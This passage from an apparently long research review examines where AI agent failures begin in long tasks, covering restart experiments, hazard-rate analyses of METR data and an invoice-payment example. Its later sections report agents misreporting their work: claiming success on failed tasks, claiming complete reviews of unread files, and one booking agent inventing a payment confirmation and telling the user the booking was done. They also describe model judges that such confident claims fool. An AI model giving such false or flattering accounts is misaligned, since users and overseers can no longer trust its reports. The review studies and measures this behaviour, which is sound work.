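$$t_{\mathrm{pnr}} = \min\{t : \overline{U}(h_s) \le 0.15 \ \text{for all } s \ge t\}$$

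In practice, 24 restarts without a success are enough, and a single success among the 24 is too many.

The study ran an agent built on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, eight times on each of 150 software-repair tasks. It used only failures on tasks that the agent solved two to six times, because an agent that always fails has no chance of success to lose. This left 21 tasks, from which the study measured curves for 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 restarts per run. A failure is called a *cliff* if one drop accounts for at least half of all the value lost, and an *erosion* otherwise. There were 17 cliffs and 30 erosions, so most of these failures were gradual.

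The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. In a quarter of the runs, the gap was about 30 steps or more. Based on the positions the paper lists for every run, the median point of no return came about 48% of the way through, and in 12 of the 47 runs it came in the last fifth. Seven of those 12 runs used all 100 steps they were allowed. A restart near the limit leaves the agent few steps to finish, so some late points of no return may reflect a shortage of steps rather than a bad decision.

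The agent was reading in 81 per cent of decisive steps, close to the 75 per cent for all steps, and editing in only 6 per cent. In one run the agent was looking for the cause of a spacing fault in a plotting program. At step 6 it attributed the fault to the wrong part of the code and searched for the relevant file. It succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before that search and in none of 32 from just after it. Because the search itself was harmless, a confirmation gate on irreversible actions would not have stopped the agent at step 6, although a reviewer at a later gate could still have questioned its diagnosis.

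The experiment covers one kind of work and two related models. The second, smaller model gave similar results in 60 failed runs (20 cliffs, 40 erosions and a median decisive step at 0.27), but more than half of its restarts ran out of steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a related method, rerunning one step at a time and measuring how outcomes change, but its validation relied on artificial failures with known causes.

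In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) tested separately where an error appears and where it becomes unavoidable, using agents that planned trips to a traveller's requirements. Among 112 failed runs, a rule-based check found 27 in which the finished plan contradicted something a tool had returned. In all 27, the agent had retrieved the correct value earlier and first wrote the wrong one when it assembled the final plan. This timing is partly expected, because the agent does not write the plan until the end. Still, the mistake was a late one because the agent already had the right value, so these cases are good evidence that the frequency reading is sometimes true.

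For the other test, Zhang and colleagues kept the first part of a failed run and let a fixed model continue it without feedback. They counted the failure as final at the last step from which that model could still satisfy the requirement. Of 20 failures, 14 became final partway through the run, four at the first step and two at the last. The sample is small and the measurement is noisy, as a single restart agreed with the majority verdict to within one step in 63 per cent of cases. They conclude that agents write errors at the end that earlier steps have already made unavoidable. If so, correcting the final plan comes too late for most of these failures, because the agent may no longer have what it needs to write a good one.

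Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, applied restarts to an agent whose work was much like the invoice agent's. It issued refunds, cancelled orders, sent emails and adjusted stock in a simulated shop. They took 62 failures that the agent tended to repeat and asked 13 models to repair each one by replacing a single action. They then subtracted the agent's success rate when they replayed its original action from the same point, so that a model got no credit for a repair when the agent might have succeeded on a second try by luck.

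The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. In the test used to select these failures, unaided agents had succeeded only 3.5 per cent of the time. A failure can therefore be final for an unaided agent but still recoverable with one well-chosen correction from outside. But the correction has to come early enough. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to change the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

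### Why readers and restarts disagree

Shen and colleagues also compared labels with restarts. They had four OpenAI models label the first mistake in each run, using Rahman and colleagues' instructions, and then restarted the agent from just before and just after each labelled step. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 107 of the 162 labels, about two thirds. Only seven labels fell on the decisive step, and 43 came after the point of no return. A human annotator with a background in software labelled some of the same runs, and five of the ten human labels tested showed no drop either.

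A label can be correct even if the chance of success barely drops at that step, so the two thirds of labels without a large drop aren't necessarily mistaken. After the point of no return, the chance of success is already near zero and can't fall much further. Before that point, an agent can make a real mistake without lowering its average chance of success, because it usually notices and repairs the mistake.

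Restarts can also miss a mistake that the agent makes nearly every time. Suppose the invoice agent confuses the two suppliers in 95 runs out of 100. Before it opens any file, its chance of paying correctly is no more than about 5 per cent, so opening the wrong file can lower that chance by only about five points. The restarts would show almost no drop at step 2, even though a reader would correctly call that step a mistake.

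The restart results are also uncertain. With 16 restarts on each side of a label, the experiment reliably detects only drops of about 0.3 or more. When Shen and colleagues simulated their whole procedure on the measured curves, it found the same decisive step only 28 per cent of the time. They consider the point of no return more dependable because it is based on a confidence bound rather than a comparison of many small drops.

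A label records whether the agent was justified in taking a step, while a restart measures how much the step reduced this particular agent's chance of success. Correcting an agent's reasoning or deciding who was at fault requires the label, but deciding when to abandon a run and begin again requires the restart value. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting at a point chosen from the measured curves would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a model labeled would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the models also label mistakes in runs that were about to succeed.

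Nobody has such a curve while a run is in progress. Zhao and colleagues tested a monitor that predicted, during a run, whether the run had already passed the point of no return. Even when the monitor was given the task's requirements, it caught only 28.8 per cent of the cases, and it rarely gave a warning before that point.

Neither method finds that failures usually start at the last step, which is the point in dispute that matters most for the claim about commit points. The delay reading therefore has the best support so far, at least in coding, question answering and travel planning. The frequency reading holds for some failures, such as the 27 plans with wrongly written values. These studies provide little evidence on the severity reading, because labels and restarts both measure success at the task and not how much damage a failure does.

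### Working through the invoice example

A calculation shows how early mistakes relate to a late loss. Suppose again that each of the 50 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of a mistake. This time, in 80 per cent of the runs where something goes wrong in the first 49 steps, the agent or a colleague corrects it before the payment. Nobody can catch a mistake in the payment step before the money leaves.

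The chance of at least one mistake in the first 49 steps is about 38.9 per cent, and one case in five escapes:

$$(1 - 0.99^{49}) \times 0.2 \approx 0.078$$

So about 7.8 per cent of payments are wrong because of an earlier step, and 1 per cent because of the payment step itself. The total is 8.7 per cent, since a few are wrong for both reasons. Nearly nine in ten of the wrong payments involve an earlier mistake, but the company loses all of the money at step 50.

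By the same numbers, step 50, the payment itself, is also worth watching. A mistake there always produces a wrong payment, while a mistake at any one earlier step does so only about one time in five. Step 50 is therefore roughly five times as likely as any other single step to cause a wrong payment, although the agent is no more likely to make a mistake there. Together, the 49 earlier steps still cause more wrong payments than step 50 does.

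The calculation applies the checks' 80 per cent chance of catching mistakes once per run. If that chance applies to each mistake separately, a run with two mistakes is less likely to have both caught, and the share of payments spoiled by earlier steps rises to about 9.3 per cent.

The assumption that mistakes are independent is stronger, and the labels of Rahman and colleagues contradict it. Suppose instead that the chance of a mistake is 1 per cent after a correct step and 40 per cent after a wrong one, close to their figure for software. The chance of at least one mistake in the first 49 steps stays the same, because a run with no mistakes so far still has a 1 per cent chance of one at the next step. The 7.8 per cent figure therefore doesn't change, as long as the catch rate doesn't change either.

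The number of wrong steps does increase. Before any errors are caught, the chance that step 50 is wrong rises from 1 to about 1.6 per cent, and in two out of five of those cases the agent has carried the error over from step 49. Counting wrong steps therefore overstates how often the agent makes new errors. But the error rate levels off within the first few steps, so step 50 is no more likely to be wrong than step 10. Errors become more common toward the end of a run only if their effects last longer. If a wrong file stays in the context and spoils every later step, the share of runs affected grows from 1 per cent at the first step to 39.5 per cent at the last.

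When one error leads to others, the larger effect is probably on the catch rate. A later check that relies on the earlier mistake, like the comparison of bank details, confirms the error instead of exposing it. If this lowers the catch rate from 80 to 50 per cent, earlier steps spoil 19.4 per cent of payments. If an independent check of the supplier's identity instead raises the catch rate from 80 to 90 per cent, earlier steps spoil 3.9 per cent, and the total falls from 8.7 to just under 5 per cent. Making the payment step flawless would only reduce the total to 7.8 per cent.

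## Estimating whether the chance of failure rises toward the end

The calculations so far assumed that the invoice agent has the same chance of making a new mistake at every step. If that chance rises during a run, the frequency reading is right, and the agent makes the payment when a new mistake is most likely. Counting late failures cannot show whether the chance rises, because the count also depends on how many runs are still going. Suppose 1,000 runs begin, 100 fail in the first hour and 90 fail in the second. Fewer runs failed in the second hour, but only 900 were left, so the chance of failure was 10 per cent in both hours.

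That 10 per cent is the hazard in each hour. The *survival curve* $S(t)$ is the share of runs that have not failed by time $t$. The hazard is the rate at which the curve falls, divided by what is left of it:

$$\lambda(t) = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}$$

### How METR fits a time horizon

Most of the debate about agents' hazards rests on data from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks that took from one second to 30 hours. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and scored only the final result. For each agent they then fitted a curve, which can be written as

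$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time (the 50% horizon), and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as $t$ increases. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For 2025 models, it was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Each task has one length, $t$, so a larger $t$ means a different task, not a later point in the same run. METR (2026) likewise stresses in a January note that a horizon is not how long an AI can work alone.

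The shape of the curve also depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. In a March note, METR (2026) refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The best-fitting curve was steeper without those failures.

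### The half-life debate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute of human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is its half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_{80} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\,T_{50} \approx 0.32\,T_{50}$$

Ord found that a curve in which doubling a task's length squares the success rate fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

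In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted Weibull curves to the same data in January. A Weibull curve has a scale $s$ and a shape $k$:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{k}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k-1}$$

The hazard is constant if the shape parameter $k$ is 1, falls if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. The fitted $k$ was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. An extra parameter always improves the fit, so Ord did not rely on the fit alone. Because $k$ was below 1 for every model, he concluded that agents' hazards probably decline as a task goes on.

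The choice of curve matters a great deal to a builder. Under a Weibull curve, the horizon for a success rate $p$ is

$$T_p = T_{50}\left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the two models give:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 1.5 hours | 41 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 2.0 hours |
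| 50% horizon | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 32% |

A declining hazard makes the agent better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. A company will not let an agent pay invoices if it gets half of them wrong, so it cares about the top rows, where the data help least. Ord reports that the Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's, yet gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. In its March note, METR tested several curves on results left out of the fit and also found little difference between these two.

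### Why a falling curve can hide a rising hazard

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve drawn across tasks need not describe what happens within a task, although the debate so far assumed that it does. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a 50 per cent chance of surviving each hour of a hard one, so the hazard is constant within every task.

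The agent then completes 70 per cent of one-hour tasks, 53 per cent of two-hour tasks and 43 per cent of three-hour tasks. Treated as one survival curve, these figures give a hazard of 30 per cent in the first hour, 24 per cent in the second and 19 per cent in the third. The hazard seems to fall because easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes as task length increases.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can even make a rising hazard appear to fall. Suppose half the tasks are easy and the agent always completes them, while its chance of failing a hard task it has not already failed is 60 per cent in the first hour, 70 in the second and 80 in the third. Overall success is then 70 per cent after one hour, 56 after two and 51 after three, so the apparent hazard falls from 30 to 20 to 9 per cent.

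Ord raised the possibility of such a mixture in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao derives from it an exact lower limit on the within-task shape. In Zhao's model, each task's difficulty multiplies its hazard, and the spread of difficulties is the same at every task length. A Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 is then compatible with any within-task shape of 0.6 or more, including 1 (constant hazard) and 2 (rising hazard). For METR's curve, the corresponding lower limit is $\beta$. Hamilton's result therefore doesn't show that hazards decline within a task, however precise the estimates are.

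Mixing easy and hard tasks also affects estimates of the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that published 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. Zhao explains that the success rate on a typical task of a given length differs from the average across easy and hard tasks of that length.

### What a second run adds

Running the same task twice helps separate the explanations, because both runs face the same difficulty. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task. In the first example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 53 per cent of the time, the same as the success rate on two-hour tasks. In the second example, where the hazard rises, both runs succeed 58 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for two-hour tasks. If the hazard fell, both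 runs would succeed less often than a single run of the longer task.

With a Weibull hazard within each task, the chance that both runs succeed is

$$m_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

so the distance between the two curves gives the shape $k$. This requires the runs to be independent once the difficulty is fixed. If a server fault spoils several runs at once, they will agree more often than they should, and the hazard will seem to rise.

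The method also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task, which Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*. Otherwise, the 58 and 56 per cent in the example could simply mean that two-hour tasks are harder from the first minute. Final results rarely show when this assumption is false. If success falls as tasks get longer, one can usually draw a single survival curve through the results, as if each task were the beginning of the next, and it will fit perfectly even if the early steps of long tasks are much harder. One exception is a longer task with a higher success rate, which contradicts the assumption.

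### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption in four preregistered experiments. The task was a chain of small calculations. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it had to multiply the previous result by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs at each length.

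The prefix assumption failed in all five comparisons. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. The gap was 14.0 and 12.8 points in a replication with two different sampling settings, and 9.5 points in the third experiment. In the fourth, which used another open model, gpt-oss-20b, with 48 and 96 steps, it was 31.5 points.

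In the replication, Qwen3-8B was less likely to fail in steps 19 to 24 when they ended a short task than when they fell in the middle of a long one. Among runs that had been correct until then, 1.8 per cent failed in those steps if the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4 per cent if it continued to step 48. This counts against the simple idea that failure is more likely in the last steps of a task.

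Much of the difference came from the longer input. The third experiment kept the number of requested steps at 24 but lengthened the lists from 24 entries to 48, which lowered performance by 11.5 points. Requesting more steps from the same long lists lowered it by a further 1.3 points, which could be chance. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered performance by 16.9 points and requesting more steps lowered it by 11.4, although some of the second drop came from runs that gave no readable answer.

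These experiments also provide direct evidence that the hazard rose during at least some runs, because comparing two halves of the same run requires no prefix assumption. If the second half had been as safe as the first, the share of 48-step runs that were correct throughout would have been about 50 to 63 percentage points higher. For gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps, it would have been 13 points higher. But these models were doing sums without tools, and the task involved nothing like a payment.

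When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate returned to roughly that of a short task. This supports handing the last part of a long job to a fresh agent, but only if someone has verified the results that agent starts from.

### METR's data read again

Zhao applied the repeated-run method to two public releases of METR's results, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model's 95% interval for the shape parameter was entirely below 1 in the main analyses, so they showed no sign of a declining hazard. Among the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the interval was entirely above 1 for all five in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one.

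This evidence that agents get worse as they go is weaker than it looks. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, to avoid shared faults, the count in the newer release was three of the five models with enough data. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the count was three of five in the older release and none of ten in the newer. The result also depends on the prefix assumption, which failed on the sums in a way that makes a hazard seem to rise. METR's long tasks may simply be harder from the start.

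It is still unknown whether the hazard rises or falls during a run on METR's tasks. The claim that it falls is no longer supported, and the claim that it rises depends on an assumption that nobody has tested on those tasks.

### Studies that vary the length

Three other studies from 2026 vary task length and report that failure accelerates. None of them compares the same opening steps at two lengths.

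Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, grouped by how long they would take a person. Mean success was 76.3 per cent for tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8 per cent for five to 30 minutes, 50.5 per cent for 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1 per cent for longer ones. They describe the decline as faster than a constant failure rate would produce. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 per cent of the shortest tasks. Assuming that tasks in the third group are four times as long, a constant failure rate would give a success rate of 0.758 to the fourth power, or 33 per cent, but the model completed 22.2 per cent.

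The same calculation for all ten models suggests the opposite, since eight of them did better than predicted. The factor of four also understates the difference in human time, because the shortest task in the third group takes people six times as long as the longest in the first. Because the groups contain different tasks, Zhao's argument about mixtures also applies in full.

How long a task takes a person was also a poor guide to its difficulty. In software, the average partial-credit score, which counts completed subtasks, fell from 0.90 in the shortest group of tasks to 0.44 in the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls.

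Khanal and colleagues found that the share of runs in which the model GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask rose from 1 per cent in the group of shortest tasks to 25 per cent in the group of longest tasks. They read this as a sign that one error leads to another. The rise could also occur because long tasks are harder from the beginning, which would mean that the prefix assumption fails on agent tasks too. However, the first subtasks differ between groups, so the rise is only a hint that this is true.

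Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, come closer to testing the same task at different lengths. Their benchmark, HORIZON, extends web, operating-system, database and robot tasks by inserting steps or combining several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in more than 3,100 runs. They report that success drops sharply after a small extension. On the robot tasks, success at four increasing lengths was 92.6, 40.7, 25.9 and 7.4 per cent for the GPT-5 model and 96.3, 25.9, 11.1 and 3.7 per cent for Claude.

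These drops are much larger than independent errors would cause. If errors were independent, two tasks that each succeed 92.6 per cent of the time would both succeed about 86 per cent of the time. But the robot agent wrote its whole plan before the arms moved, so there were no late steps at which it read a result and chose what to do next. Longer plans were harder to write, which is little evidence about hazard within a run. For the web and operating-system tasks, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably luck, so the success rate would have fallen somewhat on a second attempt even without the extension. Where the researchers inserted steps between existing ones, the short and long versions also no longer had the same beginning.

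*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks. In the task most like an agent's work, the model follows a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with chains of two and four links, 67 per cent of the time with eight and 27 per cent with 16. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87 per cent with eight links to 13 per cent with 16, where a constant hazard would predict 76 per cent. These results are the best sign of acceleration in the three studies, because the first links of a long chain look much like a short chain. They still depend on the prefix assumption, and the study did not report success partway through a chain, such as at the eighth link of 16.

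Across all the tasks, a constant failure rate per step described the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal nevertheless argues that the hazard rises within a run, because the share of correct steps falls from 58 per cent in the first third to 44 per cent in the last. That share includes steps taken after an earlier error, from which the models rarely recovered, so it would fall even if the hazard were constant. In fact it would fall further. If errors were permanent and all runs alike, a constant hazard that left 58 per cent of steps correct in the first third would leave about 5 per cent correct in the last. The pooled figures mix strong and weak models, so they don't show a falling hazard either. (The paper's projections for longer tasks are unusable, since 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2 per cent and not 42.)

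In one of Mittal's experiments, shortening the context while keeping the number of steps the same made success fall faster with length. Zhao's models did better with shorter inputs, but those inputs left out only entries the models did not need. A builder who cuts an agent's history may remove something the agent needs.

### What human time leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of the hazard per human-minute would be almost no help in judging how likely a payment is to go wrong. Suppose a person needs two hours to check an invoice and 20 seconds to pay it, and the agent has a constant hazard with a 50 per cent horizon of 10 hours. Under this model, the checking has a 13 per cent chance of failure and the payment 0.04 per cent, purely because paying is quick. If the agent actually got 1 per cent of payments wrong, the success rate for the whole task would fall from about 87 to 86 per cent, a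 drop too small to notice in METR's data.

A real danger at the last step could look like a declining hazard. If every task ends with a submission that fails 1 per cent of the time, that risk is spread over one minute of human time in a one-minute task and 600 minutes in a ten-hour task. Short tasks then seem riskier per minute, and the fitted Weibull shape parameter drops below 1.

An extra minute of human time doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as human time increases from two minutes to 30, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time at most other lengths. The human times are also uncertain. METR estimated in its March note that four in five individual timings are within about a factor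 of three of a task's true length.

### The data that would answer the question

Finding out whether risk rises toward the end, and whether a commit point adds to it, requires tasks that begin in the same way and a record of each run at fixed places. For the invoice agent, a test environment could offer three versions of every case, with the same documents and the same first 24 steps:

- The agent makes 49 checks and pays at step 50.
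- The agent makes the same 49 checks and writes a draft payment at step 50 for a clerk to send.
- The agent pays a first instalment at step 25, after 24 checks, and then carries on checking the rest of the order.

The evaluator records whether the work is still correct at fixed steps, such as 10, 24, 40 and 49, and whether the payment or draft itself is right. The main measure is the share of payments that go wrong among runs that were correct just before paying. Comparing it with the share of drafts that go wrong shows whether paying is riskier than a different last step. Comparing it with the failure rate for payments at step 25 shows whether the payment's position matters, provided that the two payments are equally complicated. Comparing the versions at step 24 tests the prefix assumption.

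The documents should be the same in all versions because longer inputs caused much of the trouble in Zhao's experiments. Each case should also run several times in each version. If the version makes no difference to the first 24 steps, each case is equally likely to do better in either version, which allows an exact statistical test. Existing benchmarks could do part of this with little extra work. Zhao points out that a benchmark that already repeats its runs only needs to generate tasks with comparable beginnings and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. Commit errors may be so rare that measuring them takes many more runs.

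## Checking that a task reported as finished is finished

A researcher can record whether a run is still correct at step 24 or step 49 because the test environment comes with the right answers. A company that gives its agent a real invoice doesn't have those answers, so when the agent reports that it checked and paid the invoice, someone has to decide whether that is true.

The software around the agent often doesn't check that the task is finished either. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks determine that a run is over, and in many of them the signal comes from the model itself. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, a run ends when the model writes text of the expected type and makes no tool call. Other frameworks give the model a tool for declaring the task complete. Most also need a limit on steps or cost to stop overlong runs, but reaching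 a limit does not show that the work is done.

### How runs end badly

The most dangerous way for a task to end badly is a *false success*, in which an agent reports that the task is done when the state of the system shows that it is not. An agent can also stop early without hiding that the work is unfinished. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was assigned a whole research project and stopped after four turns, about 65 seconds. It wrote a hypothesis and a way to test it, ran no experiments, and announced that it was ready for the next instruction.

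An agent may also act and then skip the final check. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site and received a success response that the researchers had forged. It declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order's status. Four of the six text-based agents in the study ended nearly every altered run by declaring completion, and 54 to 85 per cent of those runs had failed.

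An agent can also do the work and never submit it. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) calls this "failure to commit", where "commit" means submitting an answer and is unrelated to commit points. The models it tested are old now, but one case is still instructive. An agent had to raise the pay of security staff who worked more than 30 hours and earned less than the average for their role. It made the change correctly but used its last turn to recalculate the average, so it never submitted. The benchmark recorded a failure although the agent had changed the database. Running the task again would have given at least two of the five employees a second rise, because their new pay was still below the average.

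Checking for too long also causes problems. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that coding agents often keep working long after they have a correct fix, and that some then break it.

### Comparing claims with the system

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success on two benchmarks. The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program decides whether each run succeeded by comparing the system's final state with the state the task requires, so the agent's wording doesn't affect the result. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the agent's closing message, using fixed word patterns that agreed with human labels on 91.5 per cent of a sample of 200. The agent claimed to have completed the action in 616 runs (35.6 per cent) and admitted that it had not in 753. In the other 361, the message was unclear.

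In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents work with simulated apps for email, shopping, payments and music. They write either "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so no one has to interpret their wording. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8 per cent) of the 1,879 failed runs that had such an entry. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always write "success", and it excludes runs that ended without an entry. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

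Agents reported between 13 per cent (GPT-5.2) and 89 per cent (DeepSeekCoder) of their failures as successes. These figures come from different benchmarks, so they do not compare the models fairly. Within tau2-bench, the range was 13 to 79 per cent, and the highest figure was for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. It tended to reason about why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

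These percentages are shares of failed runs, but someone reading a success message needs to know how often such messages are false. If every successful tau2-bench run also ended with a claim of success, about 7 per cent of the claims were false (616 out of 8,762). False claims would be more common on harder tasks, even if the agent misreported the same share of its failures. If it failed half its tasks, about 26 per cent of its success messages would be false.

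False success was much rarer in the telecoms tasks, at 3 per cent of failures, compared with 45 per cent in the airline tasks and 48 per cent in the shop tasks. This may be because the simulated customer in the telecoms tasks can check the state independently, but Advani had only one such setting and 15 cases in it. In AppWorld, agents misreported 65.2 per cent of failures in the shopping app and 94.5 per cent in the music app. Advani suggests that a missing order or payment is harder to hide. In a typical false success, the agent had read a good deal and changed nothing, so a builder can catch some cases by checking whether the run contains the call that makes the required change.

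Some newer models falsely report success less often. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents control a robot arm and state at the end whether they had succeeded. Agents in the three setups wrongly claimed success in 3 of 20, 13 of 38 and 11 of 41 failed attempts.

### Why a confident ending persuades a model judge

A common safeguard is to have a second model read the run and judge whether the task is complete. Advani tested five such judges with five prompts and scored them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, even with the full task specification.

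The judges relied on tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with assertive closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs whose messages admitted failure, whatever had happened in the run. Deleting the closing message raised the score of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.58 to 0.64. AppWorld runs have no closing message, and the judges seemed to take a long series of calls as a sign of success. The best judge on these runs scored 0.54.

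A simple statistical classifier trained on the words in past runs reached 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of runs, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and it needs labelled examples from the same kind of work. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should look at, and checking the system directly where the stakes are high.

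### Reports of checks that never happened

An agent's report also describes how the agent did the work, and this description can be false even if the result is right. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context. The researchers counted a file as read if any tool's output included even one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs.

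In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 27.5 per cent, it did not mention that the review was incomplete. The share of incomplete runs with either kind of misleading report ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents led them to read more files, but when the review was still incomplete, 83 to 100 per cent of reports were misleading, depending on the model.

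Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their readers knew that more checking was needed. These rates may not apply to other work. The study used only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

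The figure from ordinary use is lower but still substantial. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2 per cent. In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged the agent and it had admitted the problem, 69.3 per cent of the claims overstated success. One agent reported fixing a missing database table, but its new code discarded every instruction for creating tables. Sorting out such a case took the user 4.3 more turns on average.

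Yang and colleagues also had a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, break each report into claims and compare each claim with the record of the run. It scored 93 per cent on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims. So a model can be useful for checking reports if it has to match claims to evidence. This is easier than what Advani's judges had to do, because a checker can find that the record contradicts the agent's account without establishing what happened in the outside world.

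The invoice agent needs both kinds of check. Suppose it reports that it compared all 12 delivery notes but opened only nine, and the other three contain no discrepancy. The payment is correct and the bank's record matches the invoice in every field. Only the log of tool calls shows that the agent skipped three notes, and a note it skips on the next invoice may contain a discrepancy. *EnvOpt* (2026) found the same problem in an automatic check of only the final state. The check gave full marks both to an agent that admitted a delivery had failed and to one that falsely claimed it had worked, because both completed the delivery later.

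### A booking that nobody confirmed

A false belief about one action can lead an agent to take others. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from joint tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. An agent had to book flights through a browser, pay for them and add them to a calendar.

The agent clicked the "Pay" button. The browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot, a fresh reading of the page. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. No such message appeared in any tool output, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and described a page of reservation details it had never seen. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers and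 the status "confirmed", and told the user the booking was complete.

The calendar events are easy to delete, but a traveller who relies on them may turn up at the airport without a ticket. If the agent had read the page again after the first click, it would have seen the problem before taking any steps that depended on that click. Baek and colleagues conclude that an evaluator should judge a run by the state the agent's tools observed, not by the agent's account of what it did.

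### Little reasoning at the last step

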